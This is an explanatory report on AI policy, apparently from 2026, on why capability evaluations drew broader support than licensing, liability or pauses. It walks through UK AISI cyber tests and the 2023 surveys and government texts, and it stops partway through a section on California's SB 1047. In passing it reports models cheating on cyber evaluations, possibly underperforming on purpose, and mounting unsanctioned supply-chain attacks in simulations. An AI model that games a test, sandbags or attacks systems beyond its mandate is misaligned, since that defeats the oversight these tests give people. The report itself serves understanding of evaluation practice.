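# Why capability evaluations became the AI policy that companies, safety researchers and governments could agree on

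## What capability evaluations are and which other policies were on offer in 2023

In 2023, four policies for the most advanced AI models had serious backers in Western countries. Companies could test their models for dangerous abilities, or let outsiders test them. Governments could require a licence before a company trained or released a model. Courts could make companies pay for the harm their models did. Or companies could stop training more powerful models for a while. The last three policies stayed contested, but testing drew support from nearly all sides, including the companies whose models would be tested and many of the researchers who most feared those models. These supporters had different interests and worried about different dangers.

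The debate followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and of GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. In early May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the heads of other technology companies went to the White House, and US agencies promised to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer protection law. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules like those European lawmakers were drafting.

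Three groups shaped what came next. The companies that mattered most were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. Safety researchers study how to keep such models from causing severe harm. Some work at universities and nonprofits and others inside the companies, so the two groups overlap. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which made an early and detailed case for testing, had authors from all three companies as well as from universities and nonprofits. The governments were chiefly those of the United States and the United Kingdom. Both later set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. The British one, UK AISI, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety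 Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and since 2026 CAISSI.

### One test from start to finish

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. Developers need such tests because a model's abilities emerge in training instead of being written in. As Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024), developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. A dangerous capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues list nine, including hacking, deceiving people, helping someone get or build weapons, and spreading to other computers beyond the developer's control. By severe harm they mean, for example, tens of thousands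 of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

For example, Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the results of a hacking test. The test is much harder than the institute's first ones in 2023, which probed models by chatting with them, but the logic is the same.

Evaluators first choose an ability and a route by which it could do harm. In UK AISI's test, the ability was carrying out a cyberattack without human help, and the route began inside a company network that the attacker could already access. Testing this on a real company would be dangerous, so evaluators use a stand-in, or proxy task. UK AISI built a simulated company network named The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimates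 that a person would need about 20 hours, which serves as a baseline for interpreting a model's score.

Evaluators next try to get the model to show everything it can do, which is called elicitation. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the usual methods: better instructions, extra training on similar tasks, ways around the model's safeguards, and software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. Evaluators must also decide how much computing to allow. On The Last Ones, the limit was 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

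Scoring was simple because the evaluators could count completed steps. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Tests with open questions take more work to score, because experts have to write a marking guide, which they or another AI model then use to grade the answers.

The last step is to interpret the result. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has access to the network. AISI drew no conclusion about companies with good security, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

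All such tests can show that a model has an ability, but failing one does not prove that the model lacks it. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, built to test attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems on the way, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with the equipment itself. In May 2026 UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A negative result can therefore soon go out of date, although the newer version's success does not prove that the earlier one could have solved it.

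A model can fail a test because the evaluators stopped too early. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million would have seen only failures. Users can also find abilities that everyone has missed. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform significantly better. A model might also do badly on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart add that failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if nobody can do the real harm without the skill the proxy measures, and they see no way to establish this for models acting on their own. Evaluators need to check successes too, since a model may reach the goal through a flaw in the test. In July 2026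 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Red teaming, audits and tests of tendencies

*Under the radar?* (2024), a review of evaluation practice by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that "evaluation" and "audit" mean different things to different communities. Three related activities are easy to confuse with capability evaluation.

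Red teaming means having people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully, to find its faults. The typical capability evaluation gives every model the same tasks and compares the scores, whereas red teamers improvise. They may lead a model through the known steps of a crime, or give it an open goal such as making a lot of money and see how far it gets. According to UK AISI, this examines a model in depth but takes so much human effort that testers cover fewer areas and usually try each scenario once. The two activities overlap because evaluators use red teaming as one way to find out what a model can do. Red teamers also look for weak safeguards, which are separate from the model's abilities.

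A third-party audit is an examination of a model or company by someone outside the company, and it may or may not include a capability evaluation. Companies can also run capability evaluations on their own models. Shevlane and colleagues think nothing can replace these internal evaluations, because staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. They also think an outside audit should help in judging whether the model is safe to release. UK AISI was more cautious in October 2024, when it considered the science too young for outside tests to certify any system as safe.

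Tests of a model's tendencies measure what it is inclined to do, rather than what it can do. UK AISI has run both kinds of test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The testers had the models' cyber safeguards switched off to find out what the models could do, so the result does not describe how the models behave for the public. Two months earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra's tendencies by measuring how often it mounted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that others rely on) in simulations.

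Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests of both capabilities and tendencies. They expected tests of tendencies to be harder to build, because a model that behaves well in one setting may behave badly in another. In the meantime, their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it acted against its developer's intentions. Under this rule, a capability evaluation is useful even when nobody can yet measure the model's tendencies.

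### Licensing, liability and pauses

Licensing requires a company to get government permission before it trains or releases certain models. Its best-known advocate in 2023 was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which would have needed a licence itself. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May, quoted in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. An agency would grant the licences and could take them away. Registration is much weaker than licensing, because a company has to tell the government about a model but need not wait for approval.

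Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm that a model causes. Someone who has been harmed sues the company, and a court decides whether the company owes compensation. Under a negligence rule, the injured person must show that the company was careless, while under strict liability the company pays however careful it was. Liability applies after the harm, but it can change what companies do beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

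A pause is a halt to training models above some level of ability, for a fixed time or until conditions are met. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the halt be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. Under the proposal, other AI research could continue, and the laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules with independent experts.

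The four policies differ in who has to act, at what point, and who has the last word:

| Policy | Who must act | When | Who decides | What happens if the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The company, or an outside tester with access to the model | Usually before release; ideally also during training and afterwards | The tester interprets the result; the company chooses the response | Nothing, unless a promise or a law ties a step to the result |
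| Licensing | The company, by applying | Before training or release | A government agency | The company may not train or release the model, or loses its licence |
| Liability | The injured person, by suing | After harm | A court | The company pays |
| Pause | Every company training models above the line | At once, or when a set condition arises | The companies together, or else governments | Training stops without waiting for an answer, and stays stopped if the pause has conditions that companies have not met |

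### Information and consequence

The most important difference is in the last column. A test on its own only yields information, whereas licensing can bar a company from proceeding, liability can make it pay, and a pause makes it stop. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual testing procedure as working out the threats, designing proxy tasks, trying to get the model to do them, and then, if it succeeds, taking some action such as holding back the release. A company can do everything before that action perfectly and still release the model. A law that makes testing compulsory can punish a company for skipping the test, but unless it also requires a response to bad results, the company remains free to ignore them.

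The effects of an evaluation result depend on what people choose to do about it. A worrying result may alarm a company's leaders, or later show a court that the company knew of a danger. In early 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society, who reported that evaluations do not always change company practice or release decisions. The institute concluded that regulators need new powers, possibly including the power to block a release.

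Many advocates of testing wanted the results to have consequences from the start. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that results could "inform (or bind)" decisions about training and release, so a test could either advise a developer or restrict what it does. They recommended that developers delay or pause training after sufficiently worrying results, and that governments consider requiring outside audits and making clear that companies should not release models that pose extreme risks. A company can attach consequences to a test without a law by making a conditional commitment, a promise to take a specified protective step, which could include stopping, if the test shows a specified level of ability. The company then chooses its response before it knows the result, though it can later change a voluntary promise.

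Testing was also useful for the rival policies. An agency that licenses models above a threshold of ability needs some way to measure ability, and at the Senate hearing Altman proposed safety standards built around dangerous capability evaluations. In its letter calling for the pause, the Future of Life Institute also asked for "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem" and for liability. People could therefore support testing without taking a view on the other three policies. They could back it as a first step towards licences or a pause, or because it required neither.

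## What was agreed in 2023, by whom, and how far the agreement went

The best evidence of what experts agreed on is a survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, ran between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The four official texts that followed between July and December show what companies and governments were willing to endorse, which was much less specific.

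### The GovAI survey

GovAI asked 92 experts what "AGI labs" should do, and 51 responded (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The term "AGI labs" covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which say they want to build AGI, as well as Microsoft and Meta. Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI labs, and about a dozen each came from academia and from civil society (think tanks and nonprofits).

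Respondents read 50 statements, such as "AGI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models." They rated each from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with 0 meaning neither. They could also answer "I don't know", and the researchers left those answers out of the averages. Twenty of the statements were optional, and fewer than 40 people answered each of those.

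Of the 51 respondents, 44 strongly agreed with dangerous capability evaluations, six somewhat agreed and one did not know, for 98% agreement and an average score of 1.88. Third-party audits and external red teaming also reached 98% agreement, though one person disagreed with each.

These figures need a comparison, because the respondents agreed with almost everything. The average statement won 85% agreement, and only one of the 50 fell short of a majority (that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models). What sets testing apart is its place near the top of the list, just behind a general statement that labs should assess risks before release. Support was weaker for statements that asked more of a company, above all where a government came into it:

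| AGI labs should... | Agree | Strongly agree | Average, all | Companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 98% | 86% | 1.88 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92% | 75% | 1.61 | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| register large training runs with a state body | 78% | 37% | 1.06 | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
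| notify a state body before deploying powerful models | 73% | 25% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

Registration and notification would inform a government but, unlike a licence, would not let it refuse permission. Even so, only about a quarter of respondents strongly agreed with notification, compared with 86% for evaluations.

Company respondents account for much of the drop. They supported evaluations slightly more than any other group did, but of all 50 statements, they gave the one on notifying a state their lowest average score. They did not dislike scrutiny in general, since they agreed with the statements overall more than academic and civil society respondents did and were much more willing to let researchers from rival labs examine a model before release (1.22, against 0.33 in academia and 0.17 in civil society).

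This pattern is only suggestive. Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the sectors on any single statement, though with groups this small they could easily have missed a real one. They had deliberately not named the state body in the registration statement, and they suspect this made some respondents hesitate. A respondent might be willing to notify a competent American agency but not every government.

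### What the survey leaves out

The researchers chose whom to invite, judging expertise by criteria such as publications and positions. They acknowledge that this favoured people they already knew, and that it favoured people with a record in AGI safety and governance over others such as safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power. Most of the company respondents may also have worked at one firm. Of the 12 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. The employers of the other 13 are not public.

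Schuett and colleagues think the statements' abstract wording probably raised agreement. They call this "a feature, not a bug", because others can work out the details of a practice once it has broad support. But people would have disagreed about the details. Two respondents could both strongly agree with the statement on evaluations even if one read it as a demand for immediate testing by outsiders and the other as something for companies to do themselves as AGI came closer. The statement on pausing has the same weakness, since it does not say what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous or who decides.

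Every statement also concerned what companies should do, and none covered whether governments should license models or whether companies should be liable for harm their models cause. The survey therefore shows strong support for testing, but not that experts preferred it to licensing or liability. The pause described in the survey was a response to a specific finding, unlike the six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute's open letter had called for a few weeks earlier.

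Liability did come up at an online workshop that GovAI held on 5 May for people it had invited to take the survey. When asked what stood in the way of good safety practices, participants mentioned that if a company finds and discloses a risk, the information may be used against it in court. A central theme was the need for enforcement, for example by a third party that checks whether labs follow the practices, so at least some of these experts did not think companies' agreement was enough.

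### A later survey with few company respondents

In August 2024, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 303 experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) and received 76 complete responses, only about six of them from industry. If the GovAI result had depended on company employees, it should have been weaker in this sample. The respondents also worked on a wider range of problems than GovAI's, from biological weapons to discrimination. Uuk worked at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter.

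The experts rated 27 measures by whether each would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. They were to assume that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw them. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would work, and 63% to 83% agreed that outside checks on how companies test for dangerous capabilities would. Support was somewhat lower, at 51% to 78%, for red lines set by a third party that would force a company to halt at once if its model crossed them. Asked to pick the ten measures that would work best together, almost two-thirds included audits.

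Confidence in outside testing therefore extended well beyond company staff and, as in the GovAI survey, was higher than confidence in a forced stop. The two surveys asked different questions, which limits the comparison. Uuk and colleagues warn that an expert can think a measure is effective without wanting anyone to adopt it. Their respondents also had to assume that the measures were compulsory, so the answers don't show who would have objected to compulsion.

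Licensing and liability were missing from this list too. When the researchers invited further suggestions, several experts proposed holding AI vendors liable for damage and fining those that broke the rules. Earlier, in June 2024, 15 people at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, had rated a longer list of measures, and the red lines that force a halt were among the five they rated most effective. One participant commented that audits have power only if someone has defined acceptable risk and models that fail cannot go on the market.

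### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September the White House announced commitments from eight more companies in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

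The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) contains eight commitments, the first of which is testing. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders red-team new models before major public releases. Testers were to pay particular attention to whether a model could copy itself, control physical systems, or help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and to social harms such as bias. The companies also promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of dangerous capability evaluations that they could responsibly disclose.

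The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any released by July 2023, for which the text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. The promise to test models covered only public releases, so it excluded models that a company kept for its own use.

Within that scope, the companies made most of the decisions themselves. They had to draw on independent experts but could choose which ones. The text set no pass mark, did not specify what a company should do after a bad result, and included no penalty for breaking a promise. The companies did accept that regulation might follow, since they intended the commitments to last until it covered substantially the same issues. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations.

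### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2, its main provision on testing, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. The section relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

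Companies had to tell the government what training of such models they were doing or planning, who held the model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) and how those weights were protected, and how the models had performed in red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

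This legal duty was limited to reporting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, was to write guidance on red teaming, and companies would then report the results of tests based on it. Until then, they had to report the results of any red teaming "that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on events and self-replication. Under that wording, a company that had not tested for one of these dangers had nothing to report about it. Section 4.2 also gave the government no power to stop a release if the results were alarming.

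President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The new order thus keeps testing in federal policy without restoring the duty to report. Participation is voluntary, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the order stops short of formal licensing and its effect depends on whether the major developers take part.

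### The Bletchley statement on testing

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The best-known result was the Bletchley Declaration, a broad statement on the risks and benefits of AI that China signed along with the Western countries. A smaller group discussed testing on the second day, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome.

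That document names ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also names the European Union and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google's subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It does not name China. The document was the British chair's statement of what the participants had agreed in the session. It bound none of them, and they did not sign it, though they are often called signatories.

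The participants agreed that someone should assess new frontier models for harmful capabilities before and after release. Developers were responsible for testing their own models. Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", and planned to build their own ability to test "depending on their circumstances". They also agreed to share results with other countries where this was safe, and to work towards common standards in due course. Britain launched UK AISI at the summit as its contribution. But no company committed to giving a government access to a particular model, or to waiting for the government's result before releasing one.

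Still, this went further than the July commitments in one respect, because governments now claimed a role in the testing. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) presents this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging their models' safety. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said companies should not be left to "mark their own homework". Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both welcomed the new institute.

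The governments' comments in the same release show that the wording left them room to differ. Singapore's minister agreed with the principle that governments should learn to test frontier models. The German government said only that it had noted the institute with interest and was looking into cooperation. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, supported the statement and asked for more than it contained. He said voluntary commitments were good but "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

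### The EU AI Act

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Unlike the three earlier texts, the Act makes testing itself compulsory. Article 55 requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing (red teaming). Systemic risk is, roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from a model's advanced capabilities and wide reach. The Act treats a model as carrying this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

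The EU AI Act's *Recital 114*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, adds that companies should test models, particularly before first putting them on the market. They may use "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so on this wording a company's own staff can do the work.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also run its own evaluations under the EU AI Act's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. It can do this to check compliance when the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

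### What remained open at the end of 2023

The companies and governments had agreed that developers should test their most powerful models for severe dangers before release, and that governments should learn something about the results. They had not settled four issues that determine how much this testing can achieve.

The White House commitments applied to models more powerful than any already released, but gave no method for comparing models. The American order and the European Act based their thresholds on the number of computing operations used in training, and the American threshold was ten times higher. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have come under the European duty but not the American one. The Bletchley statement referred only to the next generation of models. These thresholds determined which models to test, but none of the texts named a test result that would make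 a model too dangerous to release.

Companies remained the main testers everywhere. The White House text also called for outside testers, the Bletchley statement gave governments a growing role, and the European Act left the choice between internal and external testing partly open. Nobody had settled how independent outside testers must be or how much access to the model they should get.

Only the European Union required companies to run tests. The American order required them to report results, and the other two texts relied on promises and plans. Several governments that took part at Bletchley therefore supported testing but had very different ideas about whether a company could refuse it.

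The three texts from July to November did not oblige anyone to delay or withdraw a model after a bad test result. The European Act gave a regulator powers to intervene but left the regulator to judge when a danger was serious enough. Agreeing on the consequences of a bad result was the hardest of the four matters, because it would have turned testing into something close to a licence or a conditional pause.

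### The European duties in 2026

The duty to evaluate models has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until a year later. In the meantime, according to the Commission, most of the relevant companies signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is voluntary and sets out how to meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models. A company that does not sign must show that it complies in another way.

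Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, and to require a company to reduce a risk. It can also make a company restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European duties are the only part of what was agreed in 2023 that lets a regulator attach legal consequences to test results.

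The European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, which contains the testing duty.

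The Commission's tone hardened in September after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that companies should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases", though he did not announce a recall. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

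The testing duty was also not delayed, unlike some other parts of the Act. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category defined by how people use a system, to December 2027 and in some cases August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the proposed delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The proposal tied the delay to technical standards that were not yet ready, so the difference in timing is not simply a sign that testing was more popular. The same article cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget too small for the work ahead.

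Europe has not fully settled who should test AI models. In July 2026 the AI Office presented a draft scoring system for outside evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The system would rate evaluators on their skills and their freedom from the company's financial, managerial or operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports generally positive feedback and some concerns. The AI Office says its views may still change as the field develops.

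## Why licensing, liability and pauses won less support

When the Senate left Washington before the November 2026 midterm elections, Congress had not adopted licensing, special liability rules or a pause for frontier models. Each of these policies would let someone other than the developer stop a model or make the developer pay for harm the model causes. Many people who supported testing did not support these policies, although their objections differed by policy.

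### The licensing proposals of 2023

Licensing had the most powerful backers of the three. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) told a Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that companies should have to test powerful models internally and externally before release and publish the results, and he recommended licensing or registration to make sure they did. In July, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would test their models, but no agency gained the power to license them.

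Senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, which quoted Blumenthal, argued that the licensing plan was not ready. The hearing had exposed one gap in the plan. Altman wanted the threshold to depend on a model's abilities instead of its computing power, but he was reluctant to explain which abilities concerned him when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him, according to The Washington Times (2023).

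Other proposals differed over what should need a licence. Microsoft's blueprint, published nine days after the hearing, proposed licensing both large models and the data centres that host them (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*). In July Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licensing companies instead of models. Their bill covered "dominant" platforms, defined by monthly users and annual sales, and required top executives to certify each year that the company was meeting its duties on matters such as privacy and fair competition.

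In September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and Republican, published a framework closer to Altman's. An independent oversight body would license companies that wanted to deploy sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses. To get a licence, a company would have to provide information about the model, test it before release, manage its risks, report harmful incidents and accept audits.

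*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., July 2023) was more hesitant about licensing than the politicians were. It points out that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It describes a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, which a developer would get and keep by showing that it met safety standards. A further licence to develop such models might be useful, because a deployment licence would do nothing if a thief stole a dangerous model before its release or a company built one purely for its own use.

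Anderljung and colleagues wrote only that licensing "may become warranted" if models begin to pose severe risks to public safety. Guha and colleagues attribute the licensing proposal to OpenAI researchers, but the Anderljung paper had authors from several companies, universities and nonprofits, and it stated that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. The paper is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI, or the authors as a group, wanted licensing at once.

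### Objections from open-source developers and smaller companies

Developers of open models, often called open source, had the most to lose from licensing. They publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, study and alter the model. A licence suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if an agency tells it to. A developer that has published the weights can do neither, so an agency worried about misuse might never license a powerful open model. Developers had reason to fear this in 2023. In June Blumenthal and Hawley demanded answers from Meta about the leak of one of its models, and Guha and colleagues list a ban or restriction on open models above a certain capacity among the ideas being discussed at the time.

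Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that requiring a licence to train models would be like requiring one to write code, and would concentrate power in fewer hands. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the case at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*. He argued that restricting the most capable models to a few approved companies is itself dangerous, because it gives those companies great power over everyone else.

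Smaller companies also complained that they could not spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over enormous sales, as large companies can. Critics suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own benefit, because OpenAI and Microsoft were asking for licensing. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023) warned that licensing could leave market power with "a handful of well-resourced companies" and make the public less safe by hindering useful safety research. Guha and colleagues add that much of the knowledge about large models comes from outside researchers and open projects.

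Altman answered the worry about concentration with the threshold, saying at the hearing that new rules should not hold back smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers working at a smaller scale. An exemption would spare small developers the cost of applying, but it would only partly address that worry, because many of them build on a large open model trained by others and would lose it if an agency refused it a licence.

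### Practical difficulties

Guha and colleagues set politics aside and ask whether licensing could work. An agency would have to decide in advance which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Engineers can design a crash test to resemble real accidents, but the agency would have to test general-purpose models such as GPT-4, whose developers cannot foresee every use. Developers also change their models often, and a change made to fix one fault can alter a model's behaviour or make it easier to attack, so the agency would need a rule for which updates require new approval. Stanford HAI expected that setting up an agency with clear criteria would take months, if not years.

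Critics of licensing also doubted that it would prevent the harm people feared. In a widely reported classroom exercise at MIT in 2023, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic, and the researchers concluded that such models would soon make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They suggest that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good than controls on models. Their comparison does not apply to models much stronger than the chatbots of 2023, but it was a fair objection to legislating on the evidence available then.

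Most of these difficulties also affect testing. Guha and colleagues find that auditors, too, would struggle to agree on uniform criteria and to stay independent of the companies they examine. Poor measurement therefore cannot by itself explain why testing won more support, but mistakes have more serious consequences under licensing. A company can set aside a flawed result from a voluntary test. Under licensing, a false alarm would keep a harmless product off the market, and a missed danger would let a harmful one go on sale with the government's approval. Anyone who expected the science to improve therefore had a reason to begin with tests and leave licences for later.

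Congress passed none of the licensing plans, and licensing lost its best-known supporter in the industry. In 2023, Altman called for an agency to license and audit models. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his return to the Senate in May 2025, when he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

### Liability and the burden of proof

Liability avoids some of these problems because a court looks at one accident after it happens, so nobody has to design a test for every possible use. But the injured person has to prove a case. If a criminal uses a chatbot's help to break into a hospital's computers and a patient is harmed, the patient must show under a negligence rule that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury.

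To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Both are hard to show. In 2023 no court had settled what reasonable care means in building a frontier model, and the company holds the test records that would help to settle it. The developer can also reply that the criminal who used the model made his own decision, that he would have managed without it, or that another firm had altered it. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove a lack of care but must still prove causation. Neither rule works well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

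Supporters of liability argue that the developer knows the model best and can make it safer without waiting for a regulator to work out how. Opponents object that developers would be liable for what strangers do with their models. This burden would be heaviest for developers of open models, which anyone can modify. People who fear an irreversible disaster would also rather prevent it than rely on a remedy that comes afterwards.

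Blumenthal and Hawley's framework of September 2023 combined licensing with liability, and would have let people sue AI companies over certain harms. In June they had introduced a narrower bill that would have denied companies the protection of Section 230 in cases about generative AI. Section 230 is the American law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Neither proposal became law.

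The European Commission had tried to ease the burden of proof in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Its proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. It would also have let them presume a causal link between the company's fault and the AI's output if the injured person showed that the company had breached a duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had led to the harm. The company could then try to disprove the link. Member states and the European Parliament never agreed on the proposal, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it.

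A European liability law written specifically for AI failed, but in 2024 the European Union passed a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective system therefore need not show that the maker was careless. They must still prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage, though a court may presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The new rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury and damaged property.

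### SB 1047 and the disclosure laws

California came closest to a liability law for frontier models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. If a developer broke these rules and harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued.

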